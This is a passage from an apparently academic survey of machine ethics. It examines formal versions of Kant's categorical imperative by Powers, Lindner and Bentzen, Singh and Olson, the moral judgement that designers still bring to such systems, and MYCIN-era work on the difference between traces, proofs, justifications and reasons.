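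Both formal versions of the universal law described below use the practical reading. This reading is close to Hooker and Kim's generalization formula, so it has the same difficulty with people who play tennis when the courts are empty.

### Powers's three proposals

*Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers, 2006) outlines three ways for a machine to apply the categorical imperative. It could check each maxim for consistency, then use deontic logic to deduce from the result whether the act is forbidden, permissible or obligatory. It could use a nonmonotonic logic, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion, so that maxims can have exceptions. Or it could build a coherent system of maxims and revise it whenever it adds one, much as people revise their beliefs. Dyoub and colleagues report that these proposals remained abstract and unimplemented, and that it is unclear how a machine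 would make the revisions.

A year earlier, Powers had pointed out in *Deontological Machine Ethics* that the consistency check might forbid only maxims that are obviously contradictory. "Make a false promise to get money" is not obviously contradictory, so a machine can find a contradiction only if a designer supplies further premises about how lenders react to lies.

### Treating people as means

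Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, avoided the universal law and formalized another of Kant's principles: never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. Their program works on a model of a situation. The model lists the possible actions, their consequences, the goals of each action, and whether each action or consequence affects each person for better or worse. It also contains equations for what depends on what. In the model, one event causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first.

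An action treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals affects them positively and none affects them negatively. Lindner and Bentzen offer two definitions of treating someone as a means:

- The narrow definition covers anyone affected by the action, or by something it causes, if what affects them also causes one of the action's goals.
- The broad definition covers anyone affected by the action or its direct consequences.

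An action is permitted if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end. In the trolley case, the narrow definition of treating someone as a means permits the agent to divert the trolley, because the death on the side track does nothing to save the other people. The broad definition forbids it. Lindner and Bentzen leave the choice between the two definitions to whoever builds the model.

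Their principle can forbid an act that harms nobody. Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice pleased. Alice's happiness is a means to Bob's goal but not one of his goals, so he may not give her the flowers. He may give them if he makes her happiness one of his goals too. By the same standard, a taxi passenger has to count the driver's earnings among the goals of the ride.

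The verdicts depend heavily on what the modeller enters. Lindner and Bentzen's program forbids Bob to kill himself to escape pain because they do not list his death as affecting him positively, reasoning that a person who no longer exists cannot benefit. If a modeller entered relief from pain as a benefit, the program would permit the suicide. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, discussed below, Taylor Olson objects that the method rests on an informal and subjective notion of who is affected.

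Even the form of an equation can change which actions are permitted. In another example, Alice is drowning and Bob can either rescue her or refrain. Lindner and Bentzen write that she drowns if there was an accident and Bob does not rescue her. Both definitions then permit Bob to refrain, so they add a principle requiring an agent to choose, among permitted actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. They could instead have written that she drowns if there was an accident and Bob refrains. The two equations agree in every situation, because Bob always either rescues her or refrains, and never does both. But with the second equation, refraining causes the drowning, and the broad definition forbids it without any extra principle.

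### The universal law in a theorem prover

Singh returned to the universal law and implemented it in Isabelle, a program that helps people construct proofs and checks every step. The implementation uses Carmo and Jones's logic of conditional obligation, which *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018) shows how to encode in Isabelle. In this logic, each world has a set of actual alternatives and a larger set of potential ones, and a function gives what is obligatory in each context. One axiom ensures that the impossible is never obligatory.

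Singh added about 100 lines to an Isabelle version of this logic. Their main definitions are these:

- A maxim has three parts: in circumstances C, do act A for goal G.
- An agent wills the maxim if the agent does A whenever C holds.
- The maxim is effective if G holds exactly when the agent wills it.
- The maxim is not universalizable if it is ineffective whenever everyone wills it.

A new axiom then prohibits every well-formed maxim that is not universalizable. Singh found that the axiom led to inconsistency without the restriction to well-formed maxims. The restriction excludes maxims whose circumstances already contain the act and the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast".

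The main demonstration concerns lies and jokes. Singh defines a lie as a known falsehood whose goal requires someone to believe it, and a joke as a known falsehood whose goal does not. The only fact assumed about society is that if everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody believes it. Singh used Isabelle to prove that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible, which agrees with Korsgaard's view. Another proof showed that one may lie to a murderer who hides his intentions. Singh supplied Korsgaard's premises about what the murderer believes, but according to a comment in the code, the proof does not use them.

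Singh also wrote eight tests of faithfulness to Kant, such as whether obligations apply to everyone equally and whether the system can prohibit violence as well as broken promises. The Carmo–Jones logic alone passed none of them, a 1976 formalization by Moshe Kroy passed two, and Singh's formalization passed all eight. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Singh checked the system against the tests while developing it. Singh says the tests come partly from moral intuition.

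The printed definition of "well formed" also appears to contain a mistake. It requires that, at every world, C → G and C → A are both false. With the ordinary arrow, this means that at every world the circumstances hold, the agent does not act and the goal is not achieved. The consequences follow quickly:

1. At every world, C is true and A is false for the agent (the maxim is well formed).
2. The agent does not will the maxim at any world (from 1).
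3. There is no world where everyone wills the maxim (from 2).
4. The maxim is ineffective whenever everyone wills it (from 3, since this never happens).
5. The maxim is prohibited (from 4 and the axiom).

So the axiom as printed prohibits every well-formed maxim, including those about jokes. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", the proof about jokes can succeed only because its assumptions are inconsistent with the axiom. One of Singh's experiments supports this reading of the arrow. In it, Isabelle showed that the axiom does not already hold in the Carmo–Jones logic by producing a counterexample with a single world, where C is true and both A and G are false. The definition can be fixed by counting a maxim as well formed if C holds without A at some world and without G at some world. The proofs about lying and joking would then have to be run again with the new definition.

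Singh's system accepts only maxims already written in its logic, so preparing them is a separate problem. In *Kantian deontology for AI*, Sanwoolu (2025) proposes that transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, could form the maxims.

### Olson's logic of acting for a purpose

Singh's definition of effectiveness only compares when the agent wills the maxim with when the goal holds, and does not require that one cause the other. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson builds causation into the logic, which is called FULL (Formula of the Universal Law Logic). It adds these expressions to first-order logic:

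| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Does(a, b) | Agent a does action b |
| Causes(φ, ψ) | Doing or omitting something (φ) causes ψ |
| Wills(a, ψ) | Agent a wills that ψ be true |
| For(φ, ψ) | The maxim "I will do (or omit) φ for the purpose ψ" |
| Perm, Imp, Obl | A maxim is permissible, impermissible or obligatory |

The deontic operators apply to maxims, not to acts alone, so someone who reduces pollution out of duty can get a different verdict from someone who does it for publicity. Olson leaves circumstances out of the maxim so that agents can't add details to get the verdict they want.

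Six rules govern these expressions:

- R1: from Causes(φ, ψ), infer φ → ψ.
- R2: from Wills(a, φ), infer that a does not will ¬φ.
- R3: from φ → ψ, infer Wills(a, φ) → Wills(a, ψ).
- R4: willing anything requires certain facts to hold. In particular, Wills(a, φ) → Alive(a).
- R5: from For(φ, ψ), infer φ and that the agent of φ wills ψ.
- R6: from For(φ, ψ), infer Causes(φ, ψ).

R6 is included because a rational agent who acts for a purpose must believe the act is a means to it. As written, however, R6 requires that the act actually bring about the purpose, so in this logic no one can act for a purpose and fail to achieve it.

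To turn a maxim into a universal law, Olson replaces names with variables. The agent and anyone or anything named in the purpose become "every", while names that occur only in the act become "some". Suppose that Karli plans to make a false promise to Jan in order to have money for travel. Write T(x) for "x has travel money". Her maxim M and its universal law UL(M) are:

M = For( Does(Karli, falsePromise(Jan)), T(Karli) )

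UL(M) = ∀x( Wills(x, T(x)) → ∃y Does(x, falsePromise(y)) )

In words, everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody.

A maxim M is permissible for agent a if and only if no contradiction follows from the background facts together with Wills(a, UL(M)) and Wills(a, M). If a maxim can't be proved permissible, it counts as impermissible. This test may be hard to automate, because no procedure can confirm in every case that a set of first-order statements is free of contradiction. A machine can show that a maxim is forbidden by finding one contradiction, but if the maxim is permissible, the search may never end.

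### The false promise, line by line

Olson's proof uses three background facts:

- B1: someone other than Karli wills to have travel money.
- B2: a promise to repay causes someone to have travel money only if the person who receives the promise believes it.
- B3: people believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

None of them contains a moral term. The proof then runs as follows:

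1. Karli wills UL(M) (assumption of the test).
2. If UL(M) is true, someone makes a false promise (from B1).
3. Karli wills that someone makes a false promise (from 1 and 2, by R3).
4. If someone makes a false promise, nobody believes promises to repay (from B3).
5. Karli wills that nobody believes promises to repay (from 3 and 4, by R3).
6. If nobody believes them, no such promise causes anyone to have travel money (from B2).
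7. Karli wills that no such promise causes anyone to have travel money (from 5 and 6, by R3).
8. Karli wills that her false promise to Jan does not cause her to have travel money (from 7, by R3, since a false promise is a promise).
9. Karli does not will that her false promise causes her to have travel money (from 8, by R2).
10. Karli wills M (assumption of the test).
11. If M is true, her false promise causes her to have travel money (R6).
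12. Karli wills that her false promise causes her to have travel money (from 10 and 11, by R3).
13. Lines 9 and 12 contradict each other, so M is impermissible.

This formalizes the practical reading. Karli wills a world where false promises don't work and also wills to use one successfully there.

### Murder, leisure and two kinds of duty

In the murder case, Karli plans to kill Jan, a rival candidate, in order to be hired over Jan and hold the job securely. The proof uses two background facts, that murder brings someone a secure job only if nobody murders them, and that somebody wills to be hired over Karli for the same job. Under the universal law, that person murders Karli, so killing Jan would not give her a secure job. Karli thus wills both that the murder achieves her purpose and that it does not. Olson defends the second background fact by arguing that Karli can never be certain there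 is no such rival, but this shows only that there might be one, and the proof requires that there is.

In the third case, Karli wants time for leisure, so she plans never to help anyone. The background facts are that everyone wills leisure and that nobody can live without some help from others. Under the universal law nobody helps Karli, so she wills that she is not alive. But M implies that she wills leisure. By R4, willing anything requires being alive, so by R3 she also wills that she is alive.

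Kant distinguished strict duties, which tell people exactly what to do or avoid, from loose ones, which require them to do something sometimes and to some extent. Olson traces the difference to the form of the contradiction. A duty is strict if the agent wills both that the act causes the purpose and that it does not, as with the duties not to make false promises or murder. A duty is loose if the contradiction concerns something necessary for willing, such as being alive, as with the duty to help others. Olson notes that Barbara Herman would put murder in the second class.

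This matches the two kinds of contradiction in the worked proofs, but the formal definitions do not separate them. They require only that the relevant contradiction be derivable from the facts and the two assumptions. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so once a maxim fails the test in one way, the other contradiction can be derived too. Every forbidden maxim therefore gives rise to both a strict and a loose duty. To keep the duties apart, Olson would have to define them by the steps used in a proof instead of by what can be proved.

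The definition of obligation also has odd results for a logic meant to capture doing the right thing for the right reason. An act is obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible. Since Karli may not refuse all help to others for the sake of leisure, Olson concludes that she must help someone for the sake of leisure. R6 implies that she can fulfil this duty only if helping gives her more free time, which it seldom does. By the same definition, Karli ought to refrain from murdering Jan, and to do so in order to be hired over Jan. The proof supports a prohibition on Karli's maxim, and someone who gives up the maxim may help others for any reason.

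### One lie anywhere

B3 is far too strong. By its terms, a single false promise by anyone to anyone makes every promise to repay unbelievable. Karli's own lie is enough, so the proof never needed a universal law. The following shorter derivation is not in Olson's paper:

1. M is true (assumption).
2. Karli makes a false promise to Jan (from 1, by R5).
3. Jan does not believe promises to repay (from 2 and B3).
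4. Karli's false promise does not cause her to have travel money (from 3 and B2).
5. Karli's false promise causes her to have travel money (from 1, by R6).

The proof that M contradicts the background facts doesn't require B1 or any assumption about what would happen if everyone lied. If the background facts include even one false promise, made by a stranger years ago, B2 and B3 imply that no promise brings anyone travel money, so the maxim of borrowing honestly fails too.

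Olson credits Powers with the observation that a practice such as promising survives occasional breaches, which "every" and "some" cannot express, and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most". Singh's premise, that nobody believes a falsehood if everybody utters it, already avoids the worst of the problem. An equivalent for Karli would be that if everyone who wills travel money makes false promises, nobody believes promises to repay. The if-part is now UL(M), so the proof uses the universal law, and Karli's own lie is no longer enough to prove that nobody believes such promises.

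Even this premise is doubtful. Sesardić breaks Kant's argument into steps and disputes each one. People who lie whenever it benefits them will still keep many promises, because keeping them is often to their benefit too. If one promise in five were deceitful and nobody could tell which, a lender would still have good reason to trust a promise. Not everyone would learn that promises were unreliable, because there are always children and gullible adults, and some people still send money to strangers who email them about African fortunes. A lender may also lend to someone they distrust, expecting to recover the money in court, which counts against B2.

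Despite these objections, it is still very plausible that false promises would work less often if everyone in need made them. But line 9 of the original proof requires that they never work. Replacing "everyone" with "most people" in the premises would prove only that Karli's promise would probably fail, which does not contradict her willing that it succeed. A designer would have to add a rule about how likely success must be, and so choose a cut-off, as with the braking car.

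### Willing what is not yet true

A more basic defect is in R3, the rule that agents will whatever follows from what they will. Olson calls it a common rule of modal logic, but the usual rule, like closure in standard deontic logic, applies only when φ → ψ is a theorem. Olson's proofs also apply R3 when φ → ψ depends on background facts, as in lines 2 to 7 above. This is a problem because the ordinary arrow makes φ → ψ true whenever φ is false, as the robot examples showed.

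Karli wants travel money because she has none, so a full description of her situation would include ¬T(Karli). With that one fact, the test condemns her maxim without the universal law or B1 to B3. This derivation, too, is a new check and not Olson's:

1. ¬T(Karli).
2. Karli wills M (assumption of the test).
3. M → Does(Karli, falsePromise(Jan)) (R5).
4. M → ( Does(Karli, falsePromise(Jan)) → T(Karli) ) (R6 and R1).
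5. M → T(Karli) (from 3 and 4).
6. Wills(Karli, T(Karli)) (from 2 and 5, by R3).
7. T(Karli) → ¬T(Karli) (from 1, since the if-part is false).
8. Wills(Karli, ¬T(Karli)) (from 6 and 7, by R3).
9. Karli does not will ¬T(Karli) (from 6, by R2).

Lines 8 and 9 contradict each other. The derivation does not depend on lying, so it works for any act and any purpose listed in the facts as not yet achieved. The test would also forbid Karli's plan to earn the money by working. Olson expects the logic to permit a surgeon to cut into a willing patient to save the patient's life, but the logic forbids the operation if the facts include that the patient is not yet out of danger. Omitting the operation for the same purpose also fails the test, so the operation is both forbidden and obligatory.

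Leaving the troublesome fact out of the description would hide the problem. A machine that plans has to keep track of which goals it has not yet achieved, and a moral verdict should not change because someone wrote down a fact everybody already knew.

One repair is to restrict R3 to theorems, as standard modal logic does. This blocks line 8, but it also blocks all three of Olson's proofs, because their background facts are not theorems.

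Another way to avoid the contradiction is to attach times to statements. Karli has no money today and wills to have some on Friday. Line 7 then becomes "if Karli has money on Friday, she has none today", which is true and causes no contradiction. But under R3, an agent still wills every recorded fact. The surgeon, for example, wills that the patient is in danger today, simply because it is true.

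A better repair is to let R3 use general laws about how the world works, but not particular facts. Karli's lack of money is a particular fact, so the derivation above fails at line 8. The proof about helping still works, since both of its premises are general. So does the proof about false promises, if the weaker premise about trust replaces B3 and both that premise and B2 count as laws. However, somebody has to decide which statements are laws, and the murder proof no longer works because it relies on the particular fact that Karli has a rival. To restore it, Olson would need another rule for the circumstances an agent takes as given. That rule would have to allow the fact that Karli has a rival but exclude the fact that Karli does not yet have the job.

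## Where moral judgement still enters

Every formal test so far has needed someone to make a choice, such as which reading of "possible" to use or which facts to treat as laws. Hooker and Kim nevertheless conclude that their principles can evaluate a machine's rules "while calling on human judgment only in matters of fact", and they say they have removed any reliance on moral intuition. People still have to identify the maximal action plans, and programmers still have to apply the principles, relying on what they know and what it is rational for them to believe.

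That claim could be true of one use of intuition and false of another. A designer can use intuitions as data, as the Andersons did when they trained a program on ethicists' verdicts. A designer can also use judgement to apply a principle, such as when deciding whether an act counts as interference, or use intuitions to check results, such as by rejecting a principle because it condemns something harmless.

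Hooker and Kim clearly avoid using intuitions as data. Surveys of moral opinion need not change this. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) treats the answers as facts for applying the tests, not as a source of principles. Applying principles and checking results without moral judgement is much harder.

### Universal reasons and what to value

Kim and colleagues base their principles on the universality of reason and say they do not try to defend the particular principles they chose. A critic could say that universality is already a moral commitment to treat people alike. The best reply is that universality is a rule of consistency and does not specify which acts are right or wrong. Someone who denied it would struggle to argue about anything, since the same evidence could support a conclusion for one person and not for another.

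This reply is good, but it defends a very weak principle. A consistent egoist can hold that everyone has reason to pursue their own happiness and nobody else's. This view applies the same standard to all agents, yet gives the egoist no reason to count other people's happiness.

To apply the utility principle, someone must also decide what counts as utility. An agent that reasons about means must value some end, but this requirement gives no reason to choose happiness over knowledge, or comfort over a longer life. A programmer who valued order on the ward for its own sake could enter order as the utility, and would readily agree that order is valuable for everyone.

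Adding up the benefits is also a choice. A treatment schedule that gives two patients 10 units and 1 unit of benefit has a larger total than one that gives them 5 each, but it leaves one patient much worse off. No fact about the patients settles which schedule is better. Kim and colleagues assume that the total is a good enough approximation, but to know this, one must already have a view about what the rational choice is.

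People's preferences can't fill this gap. The Moral Machine is a website that has collected over 30 million responses to dilemmas about self-driving cars. Researchers used them to infer how much utility people assign to saving, say, a young person rather than an old one. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* objects that these utilities measure only preferences, which may come from prejudice, and that leaving race out of the dilemmas is itself an ethical choice. The same objection applies to the utility function in Kim and colleagues' own principle, so designers who survey people's preferences must still decide which ones should count.

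### Choosing a logic by its theorems

As the deontic paradoxes showed, logicians judge a system partly by whether its theorems sound right. In 2011 Gert-Jan Lokhorst proposed a robot that would do some of this work itself. The robot has seven background logics, each with its own account of "if … then". It combines each one with principles of obligation that Ernst Mally published in 1926. Theorem provers and programs that search for counterexamples then test four formulas.

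The robot rejects a logic if it yields p → Op (whatever happens ought to happen) or Op → p (whatever ought to happen does happen). It also rejects O(p ∨ q) → (Op ∨ Oq), which turns a duty to do one of two things into a duty to do a particular one of them. The logic must, however, yield Op → ¬O¬p, which rules out conflicting duties. Lokhorst obtained these results:

| Background logic | p → Op | Op → p | O(p ∨ q) → (Op ∨ Oq) | Op → ¬O¬p |
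|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wanted* | *no* | *no* | *no* | *yes* |
| Weak strict implication | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Łukasiewicz's infinite-valued logic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Intuitionistic logic | yes | no | no | yes |
| Relevance logic R | no | no | no | no |
| Relevance logic RM | no | no | yes | no |
| Relevance logic RM3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Relevance logic KR | no | no | no | yes |

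Only KR meets all four criteria. The software was a real help, since even the prover took several hours to derive the first two formulas in Łukasiewicz's logic, in proofs of about a hundred lines. But the robot cannot revise the criteria, which Lokhorst took from Mally and his commentators.

A defender of the intuition-free method can say that these criteria concern the meaning of "ought", not the rightness of any act. This is convincing for p → Op, which anyone who understands that people can break their duties will reject, but less so for the ban on conflicting duties. Some philosophers believe that people face real dilemmas, in which they do wrong whatever they do. Without the ban, R would pass as well as KR, so the choice between the two logics depends on a disputed question in ethics.

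Lokhorst also suggests that a logic should not allow an "ought" to be derived from an "is". Of the seven logics, only R meets this criterion. KR fails because it consists of R plus the axiom (p ∧ ¬p) → q, and substituting the obligation Or for q makes any obligation follow from a factual contradiction. If the robot added this criterion to the original four, it would reject every logic on the list, and someone would have to decide which criterion to give up.

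*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes LogiKEy, a framework that encodes many logics in one theorem prover so that designers can swap the logic underneath a set of rules. This makes it easier to compare the resulting theorems with the designers' expectations, but people still have to make the comparison. If the theorems do not match their expectations, the designers change something, possibly the logic itself.

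One example concerns data protection. A company ought to process personal data lawfully, erase any data it has processed unlawfully and keep the rest. It has processed Peter's data unlawfully. Using standard deontic logic, the provers derived that the company ought to erase the data, that it ought not to erase it, and that someone ought to kill Mary, who has nothing to do with the case. The duty to kill Mary no longer follows in system E, a ranked logic of conditional obligation.

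Standard deontic logic fails here whatever one's moral intuitions about killing, because it derives a contradiction from sensible rules, and anything follows from a contradiction. However, system E has the same gap as the ranked logic in the case of the missed reminder. It does not derive a plain duty to erase Peter's data from the unlawful processing alone. A designer who thinks the company now has that duty would have reason to try another logic. In this example the designer can appeal to the law to decide what the logic should derive, but no legislature has settled that for ethics.

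### Which description of the act

A formal test also needs a description of the act. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* points out that nobody can apply "Thou shalt not kill" without knowing that the relevant facts are about killing. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson calls the lack of any method for describing acts a sincere limitation. If Karli murders Jan to get a job, she also "destroys a collection of cells", and Olson accepts that Karli's maxim might pass the test under this description.

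Olson does not work through this case, but if the new maxim were a universal law, everyone who wanted a job over a rival would destroy some collection of cells. They could do that by mowing a lawn, so it no longer follows that anyone murders Karli, and Olson's proof fails.

Onora O'Neill tests the principle on which the agent really acts. Hooker and Kim can do the same, because an action plan must describe the agent's reasoning accurately. Karli needs Jan dead, and destroying just any collection of cells would not satisfy her. That is a fact about Karli, not a moral judgement. This approach deals well with descriptions that nobody acts on.

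The categorical imperative works less well when an agent sincerely sees an act in a distorted way. A slaveholder may honestly think of selling a person as selling property. Barbara Herman argues that people must learn which features of a situation matter before they can form a maxim worth testing. She calls what they learn "rules of moral salience", and the categorical imperative does not supply them.

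The autonomy principle gives Hooker and Kim a further defence. The sale interferes with the plans of the person sold, whatever the slaveholder calls it, and the slaveholder cannot rationally believe otherwise. But Hooker and Kim's exemption for behaviour without a coherent rationale also covers people who have not formulated a clear one. The confused patient who tries to get out of bed may be one of them. Suppose the patient has lived on the ward for a year and wants to go home. The patient's freedom then depends on someone's judgement of whether that is a coherent reason for getting up.

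Olson cites O'Neill and Herman for the view that choosing the right description probably still takes moral intuition and judgement. Olson concludes that the logic reduces the amount of intuition people must encode but may not remove it entirely.

### Words that look factual

Even with an agreed description, some terms in Hooker and Kim's principles are less factual than they look. Hooker and Kim assume that "interference" is clear enough for practical purposes. Suppose a robot books the last physiotherapy appointment of the day for its patient, knowing that another patient planned to take it. If interfering with a plan means making it impossible to carry out, the robot interferes. Many people would say that the robot simply booked first and did not interfere, but this relies on a view about what the other patient was entitled to.

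Kim and colleagues' later condition replaces the word with a factual test of whether both acts can happen. Under that test, the booking counts as a violation of autonomy, as do many ordinary cases of two people wanting the same thing. The designer has to choose between a factual test that forbids too much and a narrower one that depends on what people are entitled to.

A computer-checked version of an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth has a similar problem. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must claim a right to freedom and well-being, and must accept that all other agents have the same right. Benzmüller and colleagues describe how David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller formalized this argument in Isabelle. "Good" and "interferes with" start as undefined symbols, and axioms fix how they behave. Under some of the axioms, the premise that freedom and well-being are a necessary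 good for an agent implies an obligation concerning them. Under another, the obligation that they be possible implies an obligation on others not to interfere.

Isabelle can confirm that the right follows from these axioms, but not that the axioms are true of goodness or interference. Benzmüller and colleagues acknowledge that LogiKEy does not eliminate vague concepts, and they recommend that logicians, legal and ethical experts, and practitioners use the software together to explore possible interpretations.

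Whether consent is "informed" is a matter of degree. Hooker and Kim require that a patient understand what will happen if the machine reports a refusal. A designer could turn this into a factual test by requiring the patient to name the privileges at stake and answer three questions correctly. But a strict test would exclude some patients who are able to consent, and a loose one would include some who are not. To set the pass mark, the designer must judge which mistake is worse.

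The utility principle compares only the acts available to the agent, so its result depends on what counts as available. The medication case has two options, notifying the overseer or not. Asking why the patient refused might do more good than either, but this machine can't ask. In Hooker and Kim's 2018 paper, however, the agent is the programmer, who could have built a machine that asks. How much time and money an option must require before it counts as unavailable to the programmer is partly a moral question.

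The phrase "can rationally believe" may also require moral judgement, though less obviously. Evidence determines what it is rational to believe, but how much evidence is enough may depend on what is at stake. A quick glance may justify a robot in believing that a room is empty if it is about to turn off the light, but not if it is about to release a toxic disinfectant. The cut-off in the braking case was likewise a choice about how much evidence was enough, given the stakes.

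### Rules and their exceptions

A designer might settle all these terms and still leave out something important. Moral particularists believe that no finite set of rules captures everything that matters. They argue that the same fact can count in favour of one act and against another. A patient's request for a drug is usually a reason to bring it, but may be a reason to refuse if the patient is addicted to it. *Moral Artifacts*, a 2018–19 student essay by Jun Kyung You, suggests that particularism might suit machine ethics better than an approach that brings every case under a general principle.

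Particularism challenges the idea of an action plan, because a plan must list reasons that are jointly sufficient for the act. If particularists are right, some further fact could always make the listed reasons insufficient. Kim and colleagues reply in a footnote that particularists accept that people use rules in moral reasoning, and that a rule-based theory need not treat every case alike. For example, a rule could require bringing the drug unless the patient is addicted to it. Engineers can also revise a machine's rules from one version to the next, as they do with other complex software.

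For a machine that does one job on one ward, this may be enough. But someone has to notice that a rule needs an exception. The engineers might add the exception about addiction because the utility principle shows that the drug would do more harm than good, which requires no intuition about the case. But if they add it because the machine's behaviour seemed wrong, they are using intuition as a check. They could instead make the reasons sufficient by adding the condition "and nothing else counts against it", but nobody could tell whether that condition held without already knowing what would count against it.

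### Checking verdicts against intuition

Olson openly uses intuition as a check. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* calls Karli's false promise "intuitively impermissible" before proving anything about it, and describes her refusal to help others in the same words. These statements are not premises in the proofs, so Olson can fairly say that the logic has no built-in moral intuition, but they do indicate which result a proof should reach. Olson also prefers the practical reading of Kant partly because it handles difficult cases such as violence, so judgements about cases influenced the choice of theory.

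Hooker and Kim also rely on a verdict when they object to the Andersons' scoring. Their example of the innocent manager works only if readers agree that no number of stockholders would make the false testimony right. But in the medication case, they keep their principles and present the ethicists' contrary verdict as an example of the risk of relying on intuition. Either response could be correct, but they do not explain how to decide which to reject when a principle and a verdict conflict.

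Reflective equilibrium is John Rawls's name for adjusting principles and judgements to each other until they fit. In *Reasonable Machines*, Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020) list it among the procedures that recent philosophers use to define reasonableness when people's values differ. LogiKEy's cycle of deriving theorems, comparing them with expectations and revising the theory works in much the same way. Hooker and Kim, citing Rawls, allow that intuition may be an important part of ethical reasoning, but add that it "is not itself an argument". Supporters of reflective equilibrium can agree, since they treat an intuitive judgement as evidence, which other considerations may outweigh.

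A theorist who refused to count any verdict as evidence could still reject a principle for contradicting itself, relying on a false claim about the world, or giving no answer when an agent has to act. But some terrible principles would pass these tests. "Obey the tallest person in the room" is consistent, depends only on heights that are easy to measure, and nearly always gives an answer. Hooker and Kim have tried to derive their principles from the nature of reasons, which nobody has done for this one. But their derivations need extra premises, and verdicts are one of the main ways to find out whether those premises are sound. When the generalization formula implied that playing tennis on a quiet Sunday morning was wrong, philosophers mostly tried to repair the formula instead of accepting that conclusion.

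Designers also have good reason not to give verdicts too much weight. Many people once found slavery acceptable, and a method that always gave way to common verdicts could not have corrected them. The experiments in which the order of cases changed philosophers' answers are another reason for caution. A sensible designer would give more weight to verdicts that stay the same when the order and wording of cases change, but would not treat even those as final.

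### How much the method removes

Hooker and Kim's method removes the need to consult ethicists about every new rule. Once a designer has chosen the principles, the measure of utility, the definitions and the cut-offs, anyone can apply them to a rule and look for the premise that led to an unwelcome result. That is a considerable advantage over a principle that a program has fitted to verdicts. But the designer's choices are partly moral, so the method still requires human judgement about moral questions as well as matters of fact.

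Hooker and Kim propose an "ethical blocks world", a simplified setting in which every agent has precisely defined action plans and ethical assessment is purely computational. A machine could assess plans there without human judgement because the people who built the setting would already have decided what the plans were and what counted as interfering with them.

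## Trace, proof, justification and reason

Hooker and Kim also claim that a machine can explain an act "simply by citing the maximal action plan" behind it. Whether this is enough depends on what the person asking wants to know.

Suppose that a patient in a care home takes a medicine every evening to prevent disorientation. On moving in, the patient agreed that the robot would report any refusal. One evening the patient refuses the dose, the robot tells the nurse, and the patient asks, "Why did you tell the nurse?" The robot could truthfully give any of four answers:

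| Kind of answer | The robot's answer | What the patient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | You refused the dose, your file records that you agreed to reports, and my rule is to tell the nurse when both are true. | Correct a wrong fact or spot a rule that fired by mistake |
| Proof | The home permits any act whose plan passes its ethical tests. My plan passes them and applied to you tonight, so I was permitted to tell the nurse. | Check each step and find the premise to dispute |
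| Justification | The rule is a good one because missed doses leave people disoriented, a nurse can act in time, and it covers only people who have agreed to it. | Judge whether the rule is good and whether tonight should have been an exception |
| Normative reason | You were likely to be disoriented by midnight, and the nurse could prevent it. | Weigh it against the reasons for keeping quiet |

A trace is an ordered record of the rules and facts a machine used to reach a decision. A proof derives a statement from premises by valid steps. A justification is an account of why a decision was good. A normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of an act, whether or not it motivated the agent.

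One of these answers can be available when another is not. If a software fault made the robot call the nurse at eight every evening, telling the nurse tonight might still have been justified, and only the trace would reveal the fault. If a doctor had already given the patient the same medicine by injection, the rule would still be good in general, but there would have been no reason to tell the nurse this time.

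AI researchers use the word "justification" inconsistently. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, quote a survey by Biran and Cotton, who hold that a justification explains why a decision is good, whether or not it explains how the decision was made. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, use an older definition, under which a justification gives the rationale behind each step of an inference, so a proof is a justification. They note that ethicists usually distinguish an explanation, which gives reasons why something happened, from a justification, which gives reasons why it is good that it happened. The table uses the ethicists' definitions.

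### What MYCIN could not answer

Designers of expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human experts, met this problem in the 1970s. The best-known case is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. Its explanations began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the LISP code for the rule MYCIN was working on. The team realized that doctors would find the rule useful if it were translated into English. Randall Davis later turned the command into WHY and added another, HOW.

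A doctor could type WHY whenever MYCIN asked a question. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, reproduces a consultation about a patient with meningitis. MYCIN asked whether the patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. It answered the first WHY with the rule that a patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed, and the second with the rule that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not been taking steroids. The third WHY produced the rule that, in bacterial meningitis, taking steroids is evidence for *E. coli* and two other kinds of bacteria. Each WHY moved one rule closer to MYCIN's goal of identifying the organism. HOW went in the other direction, from a conclusion back to the rules and answers that had led to it.

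A doctor could use these replays to catch a wrong answer or a badly written rule. Their limits became clear when Clancey tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The reason is that the drug builds up in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but the rules included neither fact, so MYCIN could only repeat the rule to a student who asked about it. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that this rule puzzled him in 1975, even though he knew what all the words meant.

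The missing justification matters outside the classroom too. Suppose a seven-year-old has a dangerous infection that only tetracycline will cure. A doctor who knows that the rule protects teeth will break it, but a program that has only the rule cannot work out that this case is different. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, an earlier version of Clancey's article, makes the general point that experts can break a rule in unusual cases because they can reason about its justification.

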